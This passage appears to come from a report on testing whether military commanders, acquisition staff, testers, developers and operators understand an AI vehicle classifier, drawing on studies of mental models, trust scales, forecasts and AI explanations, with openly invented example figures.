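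Suppose, for all four roles, that testers have measured the classifier under four conditions. It labels 95% of vehicles correctly in daylight, 85% at dusk, 60% in forest and 40% in snow. (These figures are invented, as are the people's answers to them.)

### Commanders set limits

A tabletop scenario is a mission that people talk through with maps and a story but no troops. Before it starts, the evaluator should ask the commander how many wrong labels per hundred vehicles he would accept on this mission. If he says 20, then by his own standard he should permit the classifier in daylight and at dusk, and forbid it in forest and snow. Without his answer, the evaluator couldn't tell why he banned it at dusk. He might greatly overestimate the errors, or he might expect 15 and consider that too many, which is his decision to make.

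The commander then reads the weather forecast, the expected traffic and the number of operators on shift, and writes the limits he would put in an order. The evaluator changes one fact at a time, such as adding snow, replacing the road with a forest, or moving half the operators to another task. After each change, the commander says which limits he would alter and how many wrong labels he now expects.

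The right answer to some scenarios should be "yes", or a commander who forbids everything will get a perfect score. At least one should involve a condition that nobody has measured, such as fog, where the commander ought to ask for data or hold off. In *Trust in AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue that future commanders must understand AI well enough to challenge it as well as work with it. In practice a commander will often have to challenge a colleague who is quoting a figure, so another scenario could have a staff officer recommend the classifier for a snowy valley because "it got 95% in the trials".

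During the assessment, the commander should have the same documents and staff as on a real mission, because he doesn't need to know error rates from memory. If a staff officer corrects him and he changes the order, the headquarters has made the right decision. The evaluator should still record who knew the answer, because that officer may soon move to another job.

### Acquisition staff read a test report

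Acquisition staff can be given a short report and a set of statements, and asked whether the report supports each statement, contradicts it or doesn't say. Suppose the report reads: "Version 2 labelled 950 of 1,000 vehicles correctly. We filmed all the clips in daylight." The statements might be:

1. "In the trial, about one label in twenty was wrong." (Supported.)
2. "The trial covered dusk." (Contradicted.)
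3. "Version 2 will be right 95% of the time in snow." (Doesn't say.)
4. "Version 2 gets every truck right that version 1 got right." (Doesn't say.)
5. "If the screen reads 'rocket launcher', there is a 95% chance that the vehicle is one." (Doesn't say.)

The fifth statement is the hardest, because the answer depends on how many launchers are on the road. Someone who answers "doesn't say" every time gets three out of five, so a longer test needs more statements that the report confirms or contradicts. The evaluator should finish by asking what the officer would want to see before accepting version 2 for a winter deployment. A useful answer would specify a trial in snow, since "more testing" is too vague to put in a contract.

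Another exercise is to give the officer a diagram of the whole system and ask which parts use AI. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study of military testing from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns of "hidden AI" that users or testers may not know is there. An officer who can't find this AI on the diagram probably hasn't asked the supplier about it.

### Testers and developers write down forecasts

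Testers and developers can write down their expectations before each test event. A tester might forecast the share of correct labels in each condition, with a range that she expects to contain the result four times out of five. Somebody who isn't running the trial keeps the forecasts until the results are in. Over twenty forecasts, about sixteen results should fall inside her ranges. If only nine do, she is overconfident, unless something unusual, such as a week of unexpected rain, affected many of the results at once.

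The results are uncertain too. If the trial in snow used 50 clips, the measured 40% has a margin of error of about 14 points. A tester who forecast 50% may therefore have been right about the classifier, but one who forecast 90% was almost certainly wrong.

Developers should forecast the effect of each change they make. Suppose a developer adds pictures of snow to a classifier's training data. He expects accuracy in snow to rise from 40% to 70%, with no change in the other conditions. The new version reaches 65% in snow, but accuracy at dusk drops from 85% to 78%. His forecast is off by an average of 3 points across the four conditions, compared with 8 for a forecast of no change at all. That is a respectable score, but he did not foresee the drop at dusk, so he did not know to tell the commander who accepts 20 wrong labels per hundred and should no longer permit the classifier in that condition.

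Forecasts should cover the users as well as the software. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024), an account of a summit session in Seoul, reports that operators "consistently surprise designers" by how they use equipment or by not using it, even when it contains no AI. Many systems also rely on a person to fix the machine's errors, but testers don't generally check whether people do, according to the same account. Developers should therefore state in advance what share of wrong labels they expect operators to catch.

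After a team writes down such a forecast, someone outside the team has to compare it with the result and have the authority to ask about the difference. Boeing kept assuming that pilots would react quickly to MCAS even after recording a simulator test in which one didn't.

| Role | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Permits daylight and dusk, forbids forest and snow, asks for data on fog | Sets the same limits everywhere, even if the limit is a total ban |
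| Acquisition staff | Applies the 95% only to daylight and names the missing trial | Applies the 95% to snow, or says that the report settles nothing |
| Tester | Four results in five fall inside ranges narrow enough to plan a trial by | Forecasts whatever the contract requires, or gives ranges too wide to be wrong |
| Developer | Foresees what a change will make worse as well as what it will improve | Forecasts a better overall score and nothing more |

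### Agreement is not accuracy

Evaluators may be tempted to compare people's answers with one another, particularly when the measured results are late or secret. Suppose a programme manager, who runs the purchase, guesses that the classifier is right 90% of the time in all conditions, and the commander and a tester make their own guesses.

| | Daylight | Dusk | Forest | Snow | Average error (points) |
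|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 95% | 85% | 60% | 40% | |
| Programme manager | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 22.5 |
| Commander | 95% | 95% | 90% | 90% | 22.5 |
| Tester | 95% | 85% | 65% | 50% | 3.75 |

The programme manager and the commander differ from each other by only 2.5 points on average, but both are off by 22.5. They may agree because they got their information from the same source. The tester is off by only 3.75 points but differs from each of them by 18.75, so an evaluator who looked only at agreement would wrongly conclude that she was the least accurate.

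Suppose the three then meet and settle on the average of their guesses, which is about 93% in daylight, 90% at dusk, 82% in forest and 77% in snow. They now agree, but each is off by an average of 16.25 points, the same as their average error before the meeting, and the programme has lost its one good estimate. The commander, who accepts up to 20 wrong labels per hundred, will also permit the classifier in forest, where it gets 40 wrong.

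An average over four conditions can mislead too, because it treats them as equally important. If 80% of the unit's vehicles pass in daylight and the rest at dusk, the commander is off by only 2 points and the programme manager by 5. If the unit is going somewhere snowy, both are off by 50. The evaluator should weight the conditions by how often the unit will meet them, and report each one separately.

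### What research on teams adds

Psychologists have studied agreement within teams for over thirty years under the name "shared mental models". The idea was meant to explain how expert teams coordinate without having to talk (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010, *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*). Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993) proposed in *Shared mental models in expert team decision making* that a team is most likely to be effective if its members share models of their equipment, the task, how they work together, and one another's knowledge and weaknesses.

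*Team mental models and team performance* (Lim and Klein, 2006) is especially useful because it measured the similarity and accuracy of mental models separately, in real military teams. The field study followed 71 newly formed combat teams in the Singapore Army, each with seven or eight soldiers and a leader. Ten weeks after the teams formed, the soldiers rated how closely related the statements were in each of 91 pairs about their equipment and procedures, and did the same for statements about teamwork. A computer program turned each soldier's ratings into a network of linked ideas. Similarity was the overlap between teammates' networks, and accuracy was the overlap with the combined network of three experienced captains. Three weeks later, assessors scored the teams on six tasks in the jungle, such as laying an ambush and evacuating casualties.

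For equipment and procedures, performance had a correlation of 0.29 with similarity and 0.42 with accuracy. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.) For teamwork, the figures were 0.21 and 0.23. Accuracy had the higher correlation in both cases, but similarity and accuracy were themselves correlated at 0.57 for equipment and procedures, since people who are all right necessarily agree. When Lim and Klein put both into one statistical model that allowed for differences between battalions, similarity had the larger coefficient, 0.32 against 0.19. They had also expected similarity to help more when the shared model was accurate, but found no evidence of this.

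Larger reviews find correlations of about the same size. *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) combined 128 studies of 4,943 teams. After correcting for imprecise measurement, it found a correlation of 0.39 between team performance and having similar or accurate mental models, which accounts for about 15% of the differences in performance between teams. That figure pools similarity with accuracy, but the 2010 analysis that the paper updated reported them separately, with correlations of 0.30 for similarity and 0.34 for accuracy. *Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2021) found that the strength of the link varied with the make-up of the team.

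Evaluators should care about agreement in a squad reacting to an ambush, because its members have no time to talk. If they all expect the same move, they can act together even when another move would have been slightly better. A programme manager and a commander, by contrast, may never meet, have months to exchange documents, and don't need to predict each other's actions within seconds. Agreeing on the classifier's accuracy in snow doesn't help them if the figure is wrong. They do need to agree on terms, such as whether "confirmed" means that an operator looked at the vehicle or only that the software reported high confidence.

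The standard for accuracy also differs between the two cases. The Singapore study had to use the opinions of three captains, who could all be wrong. For the classifier, evaluators can check people's answers against measured results instead of expert opinion.

People can agree for reasons unrelated to knowledge. *Team Composition, Cognition, and Effectiveness* (2010), a study of 67 three-person teams, found that teams with more agreeable members had more similar mental models. The measured effect of agreement also depends on how researchers ask about mental models. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found a correlation of 0.27 between shared models and how well teams worked together when researchers had people rate how closely ideas were related. With ordinary questionnaires, the correlation was −0.05, but that figure comes from only five studies, whose results varied widely.

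Teams also benefit when members know who knows what, a finding that transfers well to a large organisation. In the review by Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, this knowledge correlated at 0.29 with performance and 0.44 with how well members worked together. An evaluator can test for it in a minute by asking the commander and the programme manager whom they would call about snow. If both name the tester, their bad guesses are much less worrying.

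### What studies of officers have measured

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had a few seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually got advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the conditions or as still going through it. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

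The cadets changed their answers roughly 40% less often than the public. They changed them nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was untested, and whether the adviser was an AI made little difference. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest that their training may be the reason.

Skill at the task is a simpler explanation for part of the difference. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than chance. People who can recognise the aircraft need less advice. The cadets' response to testing is also less reassuring than it looks. The researchers set at random whether the advice was right, and they told the cadets only that testing had taken place, not what it had found. A cadet with seconds to decide can reasonably give weight to that, but an acquisition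 officer who gave the same weight to a claim of testing in a supplier's brochure would fail the exercise with the test report.

Cadets are also far from being commanders. In October 2023, Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed more senior people, who were officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer rated their trust in AI in nine versions of a fictional war. The versions varied features of the AI such as its precision, its purpose and who regulated it. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 when the AI had the highest precision and 0.59 when it had the lowest. Officers also trusted it more for gathering intelligence than for strikes. They evidently take precision into account when told what it is. This survey didn't test whether they could estimate it themselves, but a tabletop scenario does.

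Explanations may help officers and others think harder about a recommendation. In *AI for Military Support*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes a study in which explanatory features made people less averse to advice from military AI and more thoughtful in evaluating it. Evaluating advice more thoughtfully still falls short of being able to predict it.

Neither the West Point experiment nor the war college survey set out to study acquisition staff, testers or developers. Helmer and colleagues offer the professional judgement that policymakers often understand AI testing poorly, and that how testers communicate results will be key to decisions about use. At their session in Seoul, about a fifth of the audience worked in testing and the rest mostly in fields such as law, diplomacy and policy. More of the audience disagreed than agreed that human-centred testing means measuring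 how people perform with an AI system. The poll was informal, but the answer is strange, and it suggests that a tester can't assume her readers know what she measured.

A programme that keeps its developers' forecasts will soon have better evidence about those developers than any general study. Ten test events with four conditions each give forty forecasts about the programme's own system to compare with results.

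### When people resist or suppliers keep quiet

A general may well refuse to take a test that a captain will mark. The evaluator can make the test easier to accept by running the scenario inside an exercise the general would attend anyway, putting a retired officer of similar rank in charge, and giving the detailed results only to the general. The general's written orders are also evidence of what he believes about the system. If an order already permits use of the classifier "in all weathers", the evaluator doesn't need a tabletop exercise to find out whether he thinks it works in snow, but should check whether he wrote the order himself.

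Evaluators can also avoid the problem by assessing the briefing instead of the commander, which puts nobody's career at risk. For example, twelve officers who don't know the classifier could read the commander's two-page briefing and then set limits for the four conditions. If nine of them wrongly permit the classifier in snow, the briefing is at fault, and its author can rewrite it before the commander relies on it. The same method works for a test report or a model card, with acquisition staff from another programme as the readers.

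A good result for the briefing is only weak evidence about the commander's own mental model. The twelve officers had an hour and nothing else to do, whereas he may have skimmed it between meetings. He may also have used an older system for years and trust that experience more than a two-page briefing. It is still worth asking him in person where he would not use the new system.

Forecasts are easy to game once they affect anybody's reputation. A developer who expects 85% can forecast 70% and look good when the system does better. Scoring the distance in both directions prevents this, because beating a forecast by 15 points then counts as a miss of 15 points. A tester can protect herself with a range from 10% to 95%, so the record should show how wide her ranges are as well as how often they contain the result. She could also choose easy clips to make her forecast come true, so it is better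 for somebody else to choose them. If bonuses or contract payments depend on the forecasts, people will forecast whatever pays best, which makes it safer to use forecasts only for finding misunderstandings.

Suppliers are harder to deal with because each side may withhold data from the other. In *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) point out that the companies that develop military AI are separate organisations from the government bodies that test it. The Department of Defense may have no access to a company's training and test data, and may hold sensitive mission data that it can't share. The government's testers then have to forecast without knowing what data the model learned from, and the company's developers have to forecast without knowing where it will operate.

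CNAS recommends contracts that require suppliers to share design information. Without such a contract, the buyer can still ask the supplier for forecasts, such as how accurate it expects an image classifier to be in snow. The supplier can answer without handing over any training images, and the buyer can describe the conditions as "snow, fir trees, low cloud" without naming the location. If the supplier refuses, or answers "somewhere between 30% and 95%", the buyer knows she needs to pay for a trial in snow.

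If an acquisition officer says "the supplier hasn't told us, so I don't know", the evaluator should mark the answer as correct. The evaluator should then report the missing information as a problem with the programme and name whoever has to resolve it.

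## Checking whether better understanding improves use, and how to correct gaps

An operator's beliefs about the classifier affect a mission only if she acts on them, and her actions help only if they change what happens on the road. Evaluators who have measured what people believe still need to find out whether people with accurate beliefs rely on the system more sensibly, and whether sensible reliance leads to better mission outcomes.

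### From belief to result

Another lesson on a classifier's labels won't help an operator who already understands them but lacks the time or incentive to check its output. Suppose she knows that the classifier must give a bus one of its four labels. When one vehicle a minute appears on her screen, she takes a second look at anything long and boxy that the software labels "rocket launcher". At six a minute, she has ten seconds for each and no time for a two-minute check. If headquarters wants every launcher reported within thirty seconds, she will report the bus. If her unit gets credit for the launchers it finds and nobody counts the false ones, checking only slows her down.

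The check can also fail. She may enlarge the same blurred picture and see a launcher because the label led her to expect one.

An operator can also get good results without understanding the software, for instance when a standing order requires her to check every launcher label, whatever she believes about the software.

To see where things go wrong, evaluators need to record each person's answers beforehand, what they did with each clip, and the outcome, all under the same code number. If 60% of operators know the four-label rule and 60% check the bus, those averages don't show whether they are the same people.

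The table shows an invented trial in which 40 operators saw a bus labelled "rocket launcher", once in light traffic and once in heavy traffic.

| | Knew that a bus gets a label (24) | Expected no label (16) | All (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a second look, light traffic | 21 | 4 | 25 |
| Took a second look, heavy traffic | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Second look revealed the bus, heavy traffic | 7 | 2 | 9 |

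In heavy traffic, half of the operators who knew the rule took a second look. If they did so because they knew the rule, teaching it to the other 16 would raise the number of second looks from 15 to about 20. Second looks succeeded 60% of the time, so operators would catch about 12 buses, up from 9. Giving each operator fewer vehicles would raise second looks to 25 and catches to 15. A camera good enough to make every second look succeed would also raise catches to 15. Training is probably the cheapest of the three remedies, but it would add the fewest catches here.

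The operators who knew the rule may also have been more careful in general. If so, teaching it to the others would achieve even less. Evaluators can check by teaching the rule to a randomly chosen half of the operators and comparing what the two halves do. They can test the effects of workload, orders and incentives the same way, by changing the traffic, the thirty-second rule or the scoring while keeping everything else the same.

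### When people who knew more made more mistakes

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people who knew little about AI writing tools to write a cover letter in up to 20 minutes. An AI assistant suggested up to five ways to continue the text whenever they pressed a key. The researchers had programmed it to put one spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions.

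Half the participants, chosen at random, first watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it works, for instance that a language model writes a list of suggestions and the software filters them before showing any. The second group did better on questions about how the assistant works, but their letters contained moderately more errors per word (a difference of 0.67 of a standard deviation). The researchers had expected this group to write better letters. They also accepted more suggestions containing mistakes, relative to the length of their letters. The two groups did not differ reliably in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions, or in how relevant and well written the researchers judged their letters to be.

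Rismani and colleagues suggest that learning how the assistant worked may have made people trust it too much, though they don't claim to have shown this. A better explanation may be the content of the longer video, which taught people how the assistant produced its suggestions but did not help them work out which ones would contain a mistake. Hearing that the software filters its suggestions might even have led some people to think it had already removed the bad ones. By contrast, Kieras and Bovair's diagram of the phaser panel helped because people could infer from it what to do. The letter-writing result is therefore a reason to doubt general lessons on how a system works, but it is much weaker evidence about lessons on when a system fails.

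The result is also fragile. In a pilot with eight people, the difference went the other way. Mistakes appeared in 22% of the suggestions accepted by people who had learned only how to use the assistant, compared with 11% for the others. In the main experiment, 67% of the group with the short video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the group with the long one. The researchers found no significant effect of native language on accepting faulty suggestions, but with 24 people in each group they could easily have missed one. They also used a one-sided test, and the difference ran against their prediction. A two-sided test gives a *p*-value of about 0.025, so the difference in errors would still be significant at the usual 0.05 level. Participants also had little reason to look for errors, because a spelling mistake in a practice letter could not lose anyone a job.

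### What a trust scale measures

Many evaluators measure trust instead of understanding, because a trust questionnaire takes five minutes and works for any system. The US Army's experience shows that even trust is hard to measure. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how an Army laboratory collected data from 114 soldiers at six events: a tabletop wargame, a drone demonstration, a virtual battle, two sets of field exercises and a live-fire trial. The systems included armed drones and four-legged robots.

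The laboratory wrote its own questionnaire because existing trust scales came mostly from studies of civilians or of young personnel with little experience of soldiering. In it, soldiers compared the AI with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as giving covering fire and avoiding friendly fire. The researchers ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together, on data from 67 soldiers across three events.

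The questions fell into four groups. The first concerned whether the device works and follows the mission plan, the second whether it is dangerous or negligent, and the third how it compares with a soldier. The fourth, oddly, contained favourable questions about trust that counted negatively. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version of the questionnaire "may not be a clear measure of trust", and thought this might be partly because a few questions were confusing, including some that combined two questions in one.

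The events were well suited to studying the link between attitudes and behaviour. In the virtual battle, researchers recorded how much 26 soldiers relied on the weapons, how well they performed, and how much they said they trusted the weapons. In the live-fire trial, they put 18 soldiers into three groups whose drones succeeded to different degrees, and continued until all three drones had broken. The paper doesn't report whether trust followed performance, since the team was still analysing its data. Nor does it mention asking the soldiers to predict what the weapons would do. A soldier who gives a drone 2 out of 5 after watching it break may have judged correctly that it is flimsy, or he may wrongly think that it can't find targets.

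A better trust scale would not solve this problem, because a single rating can't say *when* a person trusts the system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) defines the mental model that matters for taking an AI's advice as a function

*m*: *x* → {T, F},

which gives, for each input *x*, whether the person trusts the AI to get it right. For forty video clips, that makes forty answers. If the classifier is right on 30 of them, an operator can trust it on 30 clips in about 848 million different ways, and only one of these matches what the classifier does. All 848 million could go with the same rating on a trust scale.

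Trust is also easy to confuse with trustworthiness. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) define trust as something in a person's mind and trustworthiness as a property of the system in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, a set of slides prepared for the Pentagon's developmental testing office. They propose measuring trustworthiness with checklists about how the project team built the system, such as whether users helped write the requirements. Even if a classifier did well on such a checklist and its operator trusted it completely, she might still wrongly expect it to return a blank label for a bus.

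Trust ratings are still useful in one case, when an operator understands the classifier well but refuses to use it in conditions where it works. A low rating helps explain the refusal, and the evaluator can then ask the operator why their trust is low.

### If the team performs well, does understanding matter?

A commander might reasonably object to testing operators' beliefs about the classifier. He wants to know whether operators who have it find more launchers and hit fewer buses than operators who don't. If they do, he may not care how they think the software works.

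The Pentagon has asked for a tool that would answer his question. On 11 March 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence invited companies to propose an "evaluation harness", a common system for testing any supplier's AI. The programme is called MYSTIC DEPOT (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'*, 2026). According to Peck's *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026), the notice says that evaluation must also assess "whether human-AI teams achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". Experts would judge workload, usability and mission performance for people alone, AI alone and the two together. The tool would also simulate operational stress and failing networks, which should help evaluators find out whether people keep good habits under pressure. Neither account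 of the notice mentions testing whether people can predict what the AI will do.

The commander is right to put results first. When a trial covers the mission's conditions, its results should outweigh anything people say about the software. The letter-writing experiment supports him, because an evaluator who had measured only knowledge would have chosen the longer video. But a trial can't cover every condition, and understanding the software helps people judge the conditions that were left out.

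Suppose two crews get the same score in a summer trial. Both check every label once the light fades, when errors are more common. The first crew does so because its instructions say "check all labels after 18:00". The second does so because it knows that the camera blurs moving vehicles in poor light. In December both crews go to a northern base where dusk falls by 15:30. The first crew works for two and a half hours in poor light without checking any labels. Asking each crew in the summer why it checked labels after 18:00 would have revealed this difference in understanding, which no summer result could have shown.

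This reply has limits. The second crew's explanation helps in December because blurred pictures cause the errors there too. The explanation wouldn't help if the classifier also failed on snow, unless someone had found that out and told the crew. In conditions where nobody has measured the software's performance, the best an operator can do may be to recognise that she doesn't know how it will perform, and ask.

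### Which gaps to fix first

A programme that tests people's beliefs will usually find more gaps than it can afford to close. A reasonable way to rank them is by how often the situation comes up (*n*), how often people handle it wrongly (*w*) and how much harm each wrong decision does (*h*), giving an expected loss of

*n* × *w* × *h*.

Evaluators should base *w* on people's recorded actions, where available, because a false belief that never changes an action does no harm. In the table, which again uses invented numbers, a check takes two minutes and catches every error, and each wrong label that gets through wastes forty minutes of somebody's time.

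| Gap | Times a month | Handled wrongly | Harm each time | Expected loss a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators expect no label for a bus | 10 buses labelled "rocket launcher" | 30% | Possible attack on civilians | 3 chances of an attack |
| Operators think that rejecting a label clears it from the shared map | 60 rejected labels | 50% | 40 minutes | 1,200 minutes |
| Operators underestimate errors at dusk and don't check | 2,000 vehicles at dusk | 25% | 0.8 minutes | 400 minutes |

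The dusk gap comes up far more often than the others but wastes the least time. At a 7% error rate, skipping the check on a vehicle loses an average of 0.07 × 40 = 2.8 minutes but saves the 2 minutes the check takes, for a net loss of 0.8 minutes. The map gap wastes three times as much time, with only 60 cases a month.

Harm to a bus full of children should not be converted into minutes to fit it on the same scale. Gaps that could lead to such harm should get top priority, however rarely they occur. Evaluators should also be cautious about recording a gap's frequency as zero. Even if none of twenty operators holds a dangerous belief, as many as 14% of all operators could still hold it (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

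### Choosing a remedy

People tend to choose training first because it requires no change to the system and no new contract. Whether training is the right choice depends on what the joined records show.

| What the evaluator finds | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|
| People hold a false belief, and the truth fits into a sentence or two | Retrain them |
| They know the rule but can't see on the screen when it applies | Change the interface |
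| They must judge single outputs and have the means to check the reasons given | Add explanations |
| They know what to do but have no time, or have orders or incentives against it | Change the workload, the order or the incentive |
| Nobody can predict the errors, or one mistake would be intolerable | Redesign the system, and restrict its use until then |

For the shared map, the best remedy is probably to redesign the software so that rejecting a label removes it. The operators already believe it works this way, and changing the software is often easier than correcting forty people and then their replacements. For the bus, the developers could add an "unknown" output, though some buses would still get a label. Until that works, the commander can require a second person to confirm any launcher label before anyone passes it on. Training is a good fit for the dusk gap, as is a light meter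 next to the label.

The evaluator should test any remedy by repeating the measurements that revealed the gap. Experiments on explanations and displays show that asking people whether the remedy helped is a poor substitute.

### Do explanations help?

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports an early experiment on this with an AI agent that had learned a simple war game by trial and error. The agent made 14 decisions, each time attacking one of four objects. The 124 participants, none of them computer science students, predicted each choice and then saw what the agent did. One group saw nothing more. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the picture that most affected the agent's decision. A third saw bars showing the agent's estimate of how many points of each kind it would get from each possible attack. The fourth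 saw both.

At the end, everyone described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the group that saw none. The bars were particularly good for exposing a flaw. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked its own side at random, so it kept expecting penalties for such attacks when there was no reason to. Only eight people noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars.

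No group, however, got better at predicting what the agent would do over the 14 decisions. When the agent did something counter-intuitive, such as attacking neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group did worse than guessing. On three other decisions, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with none predicted best. Some people with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen, when "it attacks the enemy with the lowest health" would have given the right answer. That group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. The longer journal version, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds that the combined explanation placed a disproportionately heavy mental load on the people who got it.

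An evaluator who had scored only the descriptions would have recommended showing both explanations to everyone. That might be good advice for a developer looking for flaws, but an operator with ten seconds per vehicle would probably do better with one simple rule.

More recent experiments have mostly tested whether explanations help people decide when to accept an AI's answer. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 people solve visual puzzles in stages. They got 37.0% right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed when they saw the AI's answer (from 3.66 to 3.61), but the explanation raised it to 3.81 without improving their accuracy. In a second study with 100 people, those who saw the AI's answer did much better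 than those who worked alone, and adding explanations, highlighted pictures or probabilities made no significant difference.

Explanations did help in the third study, where 80 people answered verbal logic questions from the American law school entrance test. The AI was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, which is worse than if they had copied every answer. Those who also saw an explanation written by the AI got 72.5% right. They followed more of its correct answers and corrected more of its mistakes, though they still missed over half of them.

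The difference is likely because readers can check a verbal argument line by line against the question, while a sentence about a pattern of shapes is harder to verify. However, the explanations in the verbal study also came from a newer model, which may account for some of the difference. If verifiability is the reason, the vehicle classifier's explanations would also be hard to verify. An operator who reads "long body, raised structure at the rear" next to a blurred picture of a bus will find that the description fits.

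Other results are similar. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not reliably change the share of wrong advice that they overrode (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them). Explanations made people a little more willing to agree, which helps only when the AI is right. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations increased confidence in an AI's answers without making people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

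Explanations don't always raise confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 without explanations, 5.78 with one kind of explanation, and 5.70 with another. An explanation's content seems to matter more than its presence. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that pointed to specific evidence in a question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%. For the classifier, an explanation that the training data had no pictures of buses might therefore help more than one that highlights a roof.

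### Showing people more of the system

Interface changes can also please people without improving their predictions. In November 2025, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn's *Neural Transparency* tested a display of a language model's internal activity. Eighty people wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. Before using it, each person predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy, honesty and sycophancy (a habit of flattering and agreeing with the user).

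The researchers calculated the actual figure from the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers. For each trait they had the model answer questions under opposite instructions, such as to be warm and to be cold, and took the difference between its average activity in the two cases. This difference is a vector **b** that points towards the trait. If **a** is the model's activity after it reads a participant's instructions, the score is

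*s* = (**a** · **b**) / ‖**b**‖,

which measures how far **a** extends in the direction of the trait. About half the participants saw their chatbot's scores in a circular chart before talking to it.

People misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected more empathy and honesty than the scores showed, and less sycophancy. Those who saw the chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7, and at the end they trusted their chatbot more than people who hadn't seen it (5.60 compared with 5.13). But they revised their instructions no more often than the others did, and ended up with similar chatbots.

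It is unknown whether the chart improved anyone's predictions, because participants predicted the traits only before it appeared. Afterwards they rated how well they could predict unintended behaviour, and the two groups' ratings did not differ. Asking everyone to write instructions for a second chatbot and predict its traits would have tested this directly. The scores used to judge the predictions are also doubtful, because they describe the model's internal activity rather than what the chatbot went on to say. For hallucination (making up information), the scores followed the intended level only weakly in the researchers' own checks. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that some of the misjudgements may also come from converting people's ratings to the scale of the scores. People's predictions did, however, rise and fall with the scores on all 15 traits.

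A display that helps nobody may still take attention away from the task. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users welcomed explanations of an AI's suggestions for a hospital's shift plan, but the explanations did not significantly change how many suggestions they accepted or make them feel more confident. Eye tracking showed that users looked more at the explanation and less at the plan itself. Similarly, an operator who is studying a chart of the classifier's scores is not watching the road.

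### Beliefs that survive correction

People sometimes understand a true explanation but don't believe it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in DARPA's explainable AI programme. Participants who had played the strategy game StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours defended a base in the game with an AI they could switch on or off. The researchers made the AI fail in about a third of the attacks, under conditions that no human player would think of. One version stopped shooting whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

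Participants quickly formed beliefs that were hard to change. Some saw a few failures, declared that the "AI is terrible" and hardly wanted to use it again. Many treated the AI as a person. One explained that it was "scared of the big enemies", and others saw elaborate tactics in an AI that just attacked whatever was nearest. Some understood correct explanations but rejected them because they thought no human would fail that way.

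The researchers then showed participants starkly contrasting examples of the AI doing well and badly, with a consistent explanation of the difference. Participants read the explanations aloud and reflected on their meaning several times before exploring on their own. Their mental models and game results both improved. Druce and colleagues found no evidence of significant improvement before the explanations, when participants had only played alongside the AI. Those who understood a weakness could also work around it, for example by placing their own units to lure enemies out of the bottom left. This helps support the reply to the commander, because these players used what they knew to change the situation as well as to decide when to switch the AI off.

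The paper's text doesn't give the number of participants or their scores, and leaves the full results to another publication. Participants also received the examples, explanations and guided practice together, so we can't attribute the improvement to the examples alone. Still, contrasting examples are easy to make for the classifier. A trainer could show operators the same truck on the same road at noon and at dusk, then a truck next to a bus of the same length, and ask them to predict each label before revealing it.

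Training of this kind works only if the system's failures follow a pattern. The same team had earlier tried and failed to produce sensible explanations of an AI that played an arcade game well. When they made small changes to the game, such as removing enemies, the AI's score fell sharply. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations, so there was no general rule to explain. The team suggests that a simpler and more consistent AI may make a better partner than a more capable one, which supports redesigning the system.

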